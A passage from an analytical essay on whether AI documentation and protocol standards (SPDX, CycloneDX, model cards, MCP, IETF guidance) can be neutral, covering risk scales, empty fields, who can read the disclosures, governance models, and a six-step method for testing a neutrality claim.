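| It may wrongly reject these women, so a person checks every rejection | Separate fields for the group, the harm and the remedy | Free text about limitations |
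| The company rates the risk as medium | No field | One of four fixed values |

If the company sends customers only the SPDX record, they don't get the source of the power or any structured account of the women over 50. The engineers could invent a test called "accuracy_women_over_50", but a customer's software would treat it as an unrelated measurement. A customer comparing 300 models would have to pay somebody to read the free text. If the company sends only the CycloneDX record, customers don't get the risk level.

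CycloneDX doesn't make comparison easy either, because each developer chooses its own name for a group. One company's "women over 50" may be another's "F50+", and a third may report only on women over 60. A standard set of names would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which groups to include. Mitchell and colleagues faced the same problem with race and gender, and recommended using people's descriptions of themselves or stating clearly that somebody else had assigned the label.

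Neither format has a standard field for the workers' pay. Both allow custom entries, so the engineers could add it, but other companies' software wouldn't check for it.

### Whose risk levels?

The four values in SPDX's risk field are "serious", "high", "medium" and "low". They come from the European Commission's *EU general risk assessment methodology* (2015), a guide for inspectors who check products such as machinery and electrical equipment. An inspector identifies a hazard and who or what it might harm, writes a short scenario of how the harm would happen, and combines the severity of the harm with its probability to get a risk level. If there are several scenarios, the product gets the highest level among them. The level helps the inspector decide how urgently to take action such as ordering a recall.

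The guide covers economic and environmental harm as well as injury, so there is some reason to use it for AI. But it says it "should not be used by manufacturers, importers or distributors" to assess products they intend to sell. It explains that a manufacturer has to consider every relevant hazard before a sale, while an inspector usually concentrates on a fault in a product already on the market. An SPDX record often comes from the supplier, so many companies filling in the field would be using the scale in the way the guide rules out.

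The scale also works poorly for components. The Commission told inspectors to assess a component's harm by looking at the final product it goes into, because otherwise they can't know who is exposed. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it in a video game or a hospital.

The SPDX project warns in its definition of the *safetyRiskAssessment* field that these categories differ from those in the EU's AI Act. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the job-application model would normally count as high-risk however rarely it made a mistake. On the inspectors' scale, though, the company could defend "medium" or even "low", since nobody gets injured and a person checks each rejection. A customer who sees "low" in the record but not the warning in the definition may conclude that the Act's stricter rules don't apply.

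The designers of SPDX 3.0 had a fair reason to borrow a published scale. They released SPDX 3.0 before the AI Act became law, and a published scale was easier to defend than one they had made up. Still, they could have added a second field for the name of the scale, which suppliers could fill in with a few words. A company could then write "high-risk, AI Act" or "medium, product safety", and an American or Japanese company could name a scale from its own country.

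The European scale may soon be used more widely. In 2026, ISO put a draft based on SPDX 3.0, including the AI profile, to a ballot as an international standard. SPDX's definition of the scale cites Article 20 of a 2008 regulation, but the correlation table in the newer market-surveillance regulation (European Union, 2024) matches that article to its own Article 19.

### Which sections stay empty

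*What's documented in AI?* (2024), the largest study of completed model cards, examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and counted how often developers filled in each section of the site's template. About 74 per cent of the cards had something on training, compared with 17 per cent on limitations, 15 per cent on evaluation and 2 per cent on environmental impact. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did received about nine tenths of the downloads.

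An empty section doesn't prove a developer was hiding something. Many models on the site are students' experiments or small changes to someone else's model, and a developer may have put the test results in a separate paper. The counts also predate much of the site's growth. But they show which subjects people skip when nobody requires an answer, and honest answers about two of them, limitations and environmental impact, can make a model look worse.

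A blank heading at least reminds developers that a subject exists, and the wording and timing of a request can change what they write. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a large gap between the original model-card proposal and the cards developers published. It introduced a tool that prompts data scientists to complete missing sections, especially those on ethics, while they are still working on a model. The tool improved documentation in a laboratory study.

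For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score the largest developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each has disclosed about its main model, such as where the training data came from and how much energy training used. Companies can submit information and contest their scores. In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average across 13 companies was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the main facts about their environmental impact.

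The fall from 58 to 40 is partly due to the researchers adding harder indicators and new companies. The differences within one edition are better evidence. IBM's 95 shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly all the questions, so the others' failure to do so was largely a choice. The index also covers subjects that the schemas leave out. Its first edition, in 2023, had indicators for who the data workers were and what they earned, and the ten developers together got only 17 per cent of the points on data labour.

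The index awards one point per indicator, so a company gains as much by disclosing a minor policy as by disclosing its energy use. It also rewards disclosure regardless of what is disclosed, so a company that reported paying its annotators badly would score higher on those indicators than one that paid them well but didn't report it.

### Do optional fields impose anything?

The designer of a schema can reply that it only holds what people enter. Adding a field for affected groups to SPDX would not require anyone to test their model on those groups, and developers could leave it blank without consequence. Developers who care about the subject can already use free text. A template also cannot make developers honest. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity, and they doubted that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading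 ones.

CycloneDX has a field for disadvantaged groups, but suppliers can leave it blank. A blank still has consequences, because people and software act on it.

Search filters are the clearest case. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells developers that cards are optional and needn't include every section. But a company that filters the site by licence won't see a model whose developer left the licence field empty, even if the card's text names the right licence. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* points out that visitors have also been able to filter for cards that report carbon emissions, which makes those models more visible. Visitors can't filter for fair pay, because the metadata contains nothing about it.

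The emissions field is easier for some developers to fill in than for others. Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model* explains that the company's AutoTrain service tracks emissions automatically for its users, while other developers have to run a separate tracker. The page also warns that the figure is inexact because it omits factors such as the energy used to cool a data centre. Filtering for models with reported emissions therefore hides a small model trained on a laptop if its developer never measured them, while still showing models that report much higher emissions.

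It is uncertain how much this affects what people choose. The researchers who studied the 32,111 cards also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that downloads rose moderately. They added whole cards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one field or filter.

A customer can also turn an optional field into a requirement. Rajbahadur and colleagues report a study at a large multinational software company, where developers had to complete one checklist for the ethics policy and another for the legal department. SPDX records could supply every answer on both, so the company could require those fields for approval. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the co-chair of the group responsible for the AI fields lists pre-purchase checks among the examples planned for the next version.

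SPDX could answer every question on both checklists, and its designers present this as evidence that its fields are comprehensive. But a company that relies on the checklists and SPDX may never notice what they all leave out. The evidence on purchasing is also limited. It comes from one unnamed company, and the study tested whether the fields could supply the answers, not whether the answers changed what anyone bought.

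A blank field can mean several things. If the energy field is empty, the developer may not have measured the energy, may have refused to reveal it, or may never have noticed the field. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to say when they had considered a risk but couldn't determine it. A proposal in SPDX working notes would let people mark information as a "known unknown" or as "redacted". This would take developers little effort and show customers whether the information was unknown or withheld.

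### Who gets to read the answers

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would read its card and use it to "pursue remedies". Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* also includes affected people among the cards' intended readers, along with students and policymakers, but admits that one document can hardly suit them all. Critics cited in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) worry that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

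The later formats have narrower audiences, which partly explains the fields they include. Anyone can open a card on Hugging Face, but a bill of materials usually goes from a supplier to a customer's engineers and lawyers. Rajbahadur and colleagues checked their choices by interviewing ten people from outside the working group. All ten were professionals, such as data scientists, consultants and researchers, and nobody was interviewed as a person whom a model had turned down for a job. Professional readers don't always ignore fairness, since one lead data scientist wanted to know what biases a model had and which demographic groups were in its training data.

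The EU's form has a row of boxes showing who receives each answer. Companies must give some answers to the businesses that build products on their model. The EU's AI Office gets the answers meant for it only if it asks for them, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Businesses using the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
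| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the developer looked for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |

A business that wants to build a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model will therefore learn from the form that some of the training data came from web crawling, but not what the developer did about bias. The regulator can get that information, but the business is the one choosing a model. The form has no column for the public. Developers must separately publish a summary of their training data, but the AI Act keeps their answers to regulators confidential.

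There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Competitors could learn a lot from a detailed account of a training process, and a company may answer a regulator more candidly if the answer stays private. The EU can also get information through the code's separate chapter on safety and security, though the European Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. But a company could complete every field in the form and still score badly on the transparency index, which counts only what the public can see.

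Suppose the job-application model wrongly rejects a 55-year-old woman. The employer's engineers may have a CycloneDX record that names her group and describes the harm, but the format's rules give her no right to see it. If the model is on Hugging Face, she can read its card for free. But she would first have to find out which model the employer used, and none of the four schemas was designed to provide that information.

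## How neutral can a standard be made, and at what cost?

Naming the risk scale in each SPDX record would make the format fairer to suppliers outside Europe, though still not neutral. People who defend neutrality as a goal usually have improvements like this in mind. They accept that no format can be perfectly neutral but think some come closer than others, just as every judge has opinions but some still hear both sides.

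### Separating mechanism from policy

Engineers often try to make a design more neutral by building the mechanism and leaving the policy to users. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the Hydra operating system on this principle. They wanted ordinary programs, rather than the system's protected core, to decide which task ran next, so that groups sharing a machine could schedule their work by different rules. But consulting an ordinary program before every switch between tasks would have slowed the machine too much. The designers therefore let the core make the quick decisions and let ordinary programs adjust a few settings, such as a task's priority.

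Hydra's users could choose any policy those settings could express, but no other. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a paper on allocating computing power, repeats the general objection that nobody can truly separate policy from mechanism, because the mechanism defines which policies are possible. This is a good answer to a designer who claims to have left every decision to users, but separation can still be useful. A publisher can state two complete policies with one yes-or-no category and eight with three. If some publishers want one of the extra six, the larger vocabulary leaves more of the decision to them.

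Each optional feature makes software harder to test because it doubles the number of possible configurations. Ten optional features allow 1,024 configurations, and twenty allow more than a million. A large company can afford to test many of these, but a small one can't.

A mechanism also has to do something when nobody has set a policy. The AI preference vocabulary leaves this open, which lets AI companies decide. Web encryption had a similar problem. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that the IETF published a specification for encrypted web pages in 2000, but encryption was optional. The necessary certificates cost money and were hard to install. In 2017 half of the most popular sites still sent unencrypted pages by default. Encryption had protected little besides payments, and it became normal only after a free certificate service appeared, browsers began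 to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal sites.

### "Tussle in Cyberspace"

Some of the best-known advice on designing for conflict comes from *Tussle in Cyberspace*, a 2002 paper by Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues. David Clark had helped design the early internet. By "tussle" they meant a continuing struggle between parties with conflicting interests, such as people who want private conversations and governments that want to listen. They thought engineers should expect these struggles and let the outcome vary by place and over time, because the losers will break or work around a design that dictates who wins.

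They also advised engineers to keep one dispute from spilling into another. Their example was the domain name, which both identifies a machine and expresses a trademark, so a trademark dispute can take away the address that a company's customers use for email. If machines had meaningless names and a separate directory listed brands, lawyers could fight over the directory without disrupting the machines.

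The IETF's preference vocabulary follows this advice by separating using a page from fetching it. Google does the opposite by sharing one crawler between search and AI, which turned a dispute about AI summaries into one about whether publishers could do without appearing in search results.

Clark and his co-authors did not think their approach made a design value-neutral. Engineers still decide which choices to offer, and those decisions affect who wins. They also recognised that choice is a burden for inexperienced users, and expected third parties to help by rating services or supplying software with the choices already made. Those third parties then gain some of the power the engineers gave up. Cloudflare, for example, offers to manage its customers' robots.txt files, so its recommended settings may matter more than the wording of the standard.

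### Formats that rivals will share

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives AI agents a standard way to use outside software tools. OpenAI, a competitor, announced support for MCP four months later. A request for a weather forecast looks the same whichever company's model sends it, so OpenAI could adopt the format without conceding that Anthropic's model was better. Developers have since made more than 170,000 tools available through MCP. The practical argument for neutrality is that if a format settled a dispute between rivals, the losing side would have a reason to build another one, and everyone would lose the benefit of sharing.

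Rivals can avoid settling a dispute over a standard by including everyone's preferred option. In the 1980s, governments, telephone companies and large manufacturers backed a set of network standards called OSI, the main competitor to the TCP/IP protocols that now run the internet. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the committees had to reconcile so many competing interests that the specifications became enormously complex, and manufacturers struggled to make products that worked together. For example, the OSI protocol for carrying data between computers came in five classes, so two products could both follow the standard and still fail to connect. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were using email over TCP/IP to coordinate their work.

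Designers can also leave a disputed matter out of a standard, which keeps the format simple but leaves others to deal with it. MCP's specification says that users must understand and consent to all access to their data. In April 2026, the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official development kits pass a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because application developers were responsible for adding safeguards. Anthropic had a reason to refuse one proposed fix, which would have stopped every existing tool of this type from starting. But a bank has security staff who can add safeguards, while a two-person start-up may not. A format that leaves safeguards to developers can therefore favour organisations that are already strong, even if it treats everyone alike.

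### Human rights reviews of protocols

Since designers can't remove every value from a protocol, some researchers have tried to make them consider its effects earlier. In October 2014, two human rights advocates proposed studying how the IETF's standards affect human rights. Three people formed a group for this in the IETF's research arm: a lawyer who ran a Brazilian digital rights organisation, a technologist from a British free-expression organisation and a long-standing IETF engineer. The group's work led to *Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280; ten Oever and Cath, 2017). *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620; Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updated the guidelines in RFC 8280.

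RFC 9620 is mainly a questionnaire for people who write protocols. Its questions include whether a protocol works over slow connections, whether it favours one company's proprietary specification over equivalent ones, and whether it uses identifiers that persist across contexts. Engineers designing IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, discussed including each device's hardware number in its address, which would have let eavesdroppers recognise the same laptop at home, at work and at a clinic. Later standards introduced temporary addresses to prevent this.

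Besides the questionnaire, Grover and ten Oever describe four other ways to review a protocol: reading the draft closely for likely effects, interviewing experts, interviewing affected people, and studying software that already uses the protocol. They don't recommend specific practices or say how to balance one right against another. Engineers with different politics can therefore accept the review, but a designer can also answer every question and change nothing. They add that reviews at the last call are less likely to lead to significant changes.

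Few engineers seem to have used the guidelines. Cath's *The Technology We Choose to Create*, based on 65 interviews and two years of observation at the IETF, found that the advocates had limited success. Most engineers thought the IETF could not and should not prescribe how people use its protocols, and they saw the human rights work as an attempt to do that. Some said protocols have no relationship to human rights at all because they connect machines. Cath co-wrote RFC 8280 and had no obvious reason to play down its influence. *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force*, a network analysis of the organisation's email, also found that the advocates had limited success in spreading their ideas to the wider community. Only four other RFCs cited RFC 8280 as of July 2026, according to the IETF's *Corinne Cath* profile page. That is a crude measure, because engineers can use the guidelines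 without citing them, but RFC 9620 itself says that human rights impact assessments of protocols are "neither standardized nor implemented".

The scholars Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei argue that the advocates' approach was bound to fail because it assumes that a protocol's design determines its social effects. This criticism is less convincing against RFC 9620, which tells reviewers to study both a protocol's text and how people implement and use it.

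One small exercise did this at an IETF hackathon, where civil society technologists examined how websites used error code 451, which tells visitors a page is unavailable for legal reasons. CADE's *IETF RFC 7725 analysis shows data on HR can inform protocol design* reports that the technologists drafted extensive comments on the code's possible good and bad effects. This is a modest success, since the code's purpose is to make censorship visible and its designers already cared about the subject.

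### Seats, reasons and review dates

Funding can let people attend meetings they otherwise couldn't afford to attend, as it does for the EU's joint committee on AI standards, but it doesn't make anyone act on what they say.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, describe another problem, which they call the "legibility trap". Drawing on 22 documents about three uses of technology by American public bodies, they argue that institutions record the comments that fit their categories, such as a request for a clearer privacy notice, and lose the ones that would constrain them most, such as "do not install this". In Detroit, officials fully documented public participation on a police camera programme and changed nothing. Participation partly worked in Oakland, where residents had an unusually strong legal role in decisions about buying surveillance technology. Three chosen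 cases can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that participants have much more influence if they can delay or block a decision.

Rules for filling seats vary widely, even among technical organisations. At the IETF, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints most of the leaders, and a similar committee can remove them. MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, where eight companies, the most its rules allow, each appoint one member to the governing board and one to the technical committee. For three years, any of the three firms that contributed the foundation's first projects can veto changes to its charter. A sister organisation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, lists neutrality as a core value in its charter and has a separate advisory body for organisations that only use its software. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated control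 may help a fast-growing project stay coherent and secure. They don't claim that anyone is abusing that control, but they advise readers to judge a project that calls itself "open, neutral" by how it operates.

Publishing the reason for each choice is easier than giving people a vote. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which residents and community groups suggested 634 concepts for judging images of public spaces. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and the project used majority votes to turn people's judgments into a choice between two images. Many people had no preference between the images, perhaps because they saw a tradeoff or needed more information, but the final training target couldn't represent that.

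Mushkani accepts such simplification if its scope is limited, its designers document their reasons and the objections, and affected people can appeal or ask for a revision. The right to revise is the hardest of these to provide. For example, a photographer can find out from the IETF's public records why a category disappeared, but she can't restore it.

Rules for extending a format let people add what its designers left out. For decades, internet engineers put "X-" in front of the names of experimental fields to distinguish them from standard ones. In 2012 the IETF advised designers of new protocols to stop, because the temporary names of successful fields had stayed in use and software had to recognise both the temporary and the standard name. Open registration of names works better, but it only prevents two people from using the same name for different things. A small organisation can register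 a field for data workers' pay, but large companies can still ignore it.

Review dates work best when changes are easy to make. Every three years, the US Library of Congress reconsiders the exceptions to the law against bypassing copy protection. Its 2015 exception for security research covered only certain kinds of device, and the Library removed that limit in 2018. Researchers benefited without anyone having to replace equipment. The IETF specified IPv6 in 1998, but about half of internet users still don't have it, partly because it isn't compatible with the older IPv4. One review before most people have adopted a format is therefore more useful than several afterward.

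### Letting public bodies choose the values

In a 2018 article, Berkeley professors Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger used the term "governance-by-design" for deliberate efforts to embed values or policies in technology. They did not oppose the practice, but they thought public bodies often did it without enough technical knowledge and without first discussing whether technology was the right tool. Officials and companies could then hide their aims, and a public question about values ended up as a technical detail that nobody examined.

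*Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) restates the four principles of their remedy. Regulators should give priority to human and public rights. They also need broad authority and technical expertise. Policymaking should stay public, with affected people involved throughout. Designers should show restraint and, wherever possible, keep a system flexible instead of fixing values in it. The last principle resembles the advice in "Tussle in Cyberspace", but Mulligan and Bamberger want an accountable public body to make the choices that designers can't leave open.

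They take their examples from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan was a senior technology official. In one, officials asked the public for evidence on whether to restrict AI models whose weights anyone can download, and in 2024 advised against restrictions for the time being.

Putting public bodies in charge does not guarantee that their choices will last. President Trump, for example, revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. Voters could at least see who made that change, which they rarely can when a default in a file format is changed.

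A bigger difficulty is that standards cross borders. Governance-by-design suits the Global Privacy Control in California, where the signal implements a state law. But no legislature can choose values for everyone who uses a worldwide format. If several legislatures try, designers have to support conflicting rules, follow the strictest or leave the choice of values open again.

### Keep the ideal or declare the values?

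Some people want designers to keep aiming for neutrality even though nobody can fully achieve it. A designer who has promised neutrality must defend each rule to people on the other side, and weak participants can hold the designer to that promise. An essayist who can't outspend Google can still point out that a rule treats her worse. The ideal also restrains engineers who have no mandate to decide political questions, as when the IETF refused to build wiretapping into its standards.

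This approach risks hiding choices. One engineer told Cath that connectivity, which the IETF treats as a shared technical goal, "is about money". Others in the study used the idea that protocols don't prescribe anything as a reason not to discuss the protocols' effects, even though the ideal of neutrality was supposed to encourage such inquiry.

The alternative is to drop the ideal of neutrality and state which values a standard serves. Ten Oever and Cath quote the IETF's own mission statement from 2004: "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF." RFC 8890 similarly declares that end users come first. People can argue with a declared value and check whether a design serves it.

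But if an organisation may openly pursue values, people have more reason to seek control of it, and its most powerful members may choose which values it declares. Those who disagree also have more reason to leave. In 2026 NIST launched an AI agent standards programme whose stated aims include cementing "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". This is candid, but it gives a Chinese developer little reason to adopt the standards. A UN agency and a Chinese government institute are working on agent standards of their own.

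Fragmentation has many causes besides declared values, and it is already costly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international AI-related standards and reports that firms are unsure which to follow. Large firms can pay people to work this out.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a promise of neutrality makes designers look harder for bias, which would make it worth keeping, or stop looking, which would make it harmful. Cath's interviews suggest that designers at the IETF often stopped looking, while in the debate over wiretapping the promise made them look harder. A designer can reduce the risk of giving up a useful promise or keeping a harmful one by trying to justify each rule to its opponents and declaring a value only where that fails. This takes more work than making a general claim of neutrality or a general statement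 of values, because somebody has to examine each rule.

### Checking a claim of neutrality

Anyone can do this with six steps:

1. Ask which sense of neutrality the makers are claiming.
2. Run a realistic case through the format, preferably one involving people who had no say in its design.
3. Change one rule at a time to a workable alternative, and see who gains and who loses.
4. Ask for the reason behind each rule, and whether the people it disadvantages could accept that reason.
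5. Find out who could object, what they said and what happened next.
6. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only what passed.

Suppose a group of AI developers and insurers publishes a format for reporting AI incidents and calls it neutral because it "records facts and assigns no blame". Only a model's developer or the organisation using the model can file a report, and each report must give one cause: model error, faulty set-up or misuse. An incident is "minor" if nobody loses more than $5,000. The public totals leave out minor incidents and any that the developer hasn't confirmed.

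The makers' claim is about their aim and perhaps their justification. They have said nothing about the format's effects or who helped design it.

In the test case, a city's housing office replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, which wrongly tells 400 tenants that they don't qualify for help with their rent. Each tenant misses a deadline and loses 1,800 dollars, for a total of 720,000 dollars. Because no single tenant lost more than 5,000 dollars, the incident counts as minor and is left out of the public totals. If another company's model costs one customer 20,000 dollars, that incident is included, and that company looks worse than the one behind the chatbot.

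Comparing the rules with alternatives shows where the format takes sides.

| Present rule | Who gains from it | Alternative | Cost of the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only companies and organisations using AI can report | Those that would rather not report | Let affected people report too | Somebody must screen out false reports |
| One cause per incident | The office, since closing the telephone line isn't on the list | Allow several causes, including the decision to use AI | Totals by cause are harder to read |
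| Severity depends on each person's loss | Companies whose systems do small harm to many people | Also record the number of people and the total loss | One or two extra fields |
| Totals leave out unconfirmed incidents | Developers that don't confirm | Publish confirmed and unconfirmed totals separately | False reports may embarrass a developer |

The makers measure each person's loss because insurers handle claims one customer at a time, but tenants have no reason to accept that as a measure of harm. The makers require confirmation because a competitor could otherwise submit hundreds of false reports. Tenants could accept that concern, but separate totals would address most of it without hiding the tenants' case. The makers ask for one cause so that nobody counts an incident twice, much as health statisticians count one underlying cause for each death. Avoiding double counting justifies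 choosing a main cause, but not discarding the others.

The group's minutes show that it consulted a tenants' association, which said the office should not have used a chatbot for this work at all. The makers filed the comment under "user experience" and left the format unchanged. Pandey and Saxena expect institutions to lose this kind of objection. A new box for "decision to use AI" would at least let people record it, though nobody would have to act on it.

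If the makers adopt the two easiest changes, the extra severity fields and the separate totals, they can still claim that every developer fills in the same form, but not that the format merely records facts. To describe it accurately, they would have to say that only companies and organisations using AI can report incidents, that each report gives a single cause, and that a tenants' association objected. They would also have to say when the group will reconsider those two rules and whether tenants will have a vote.
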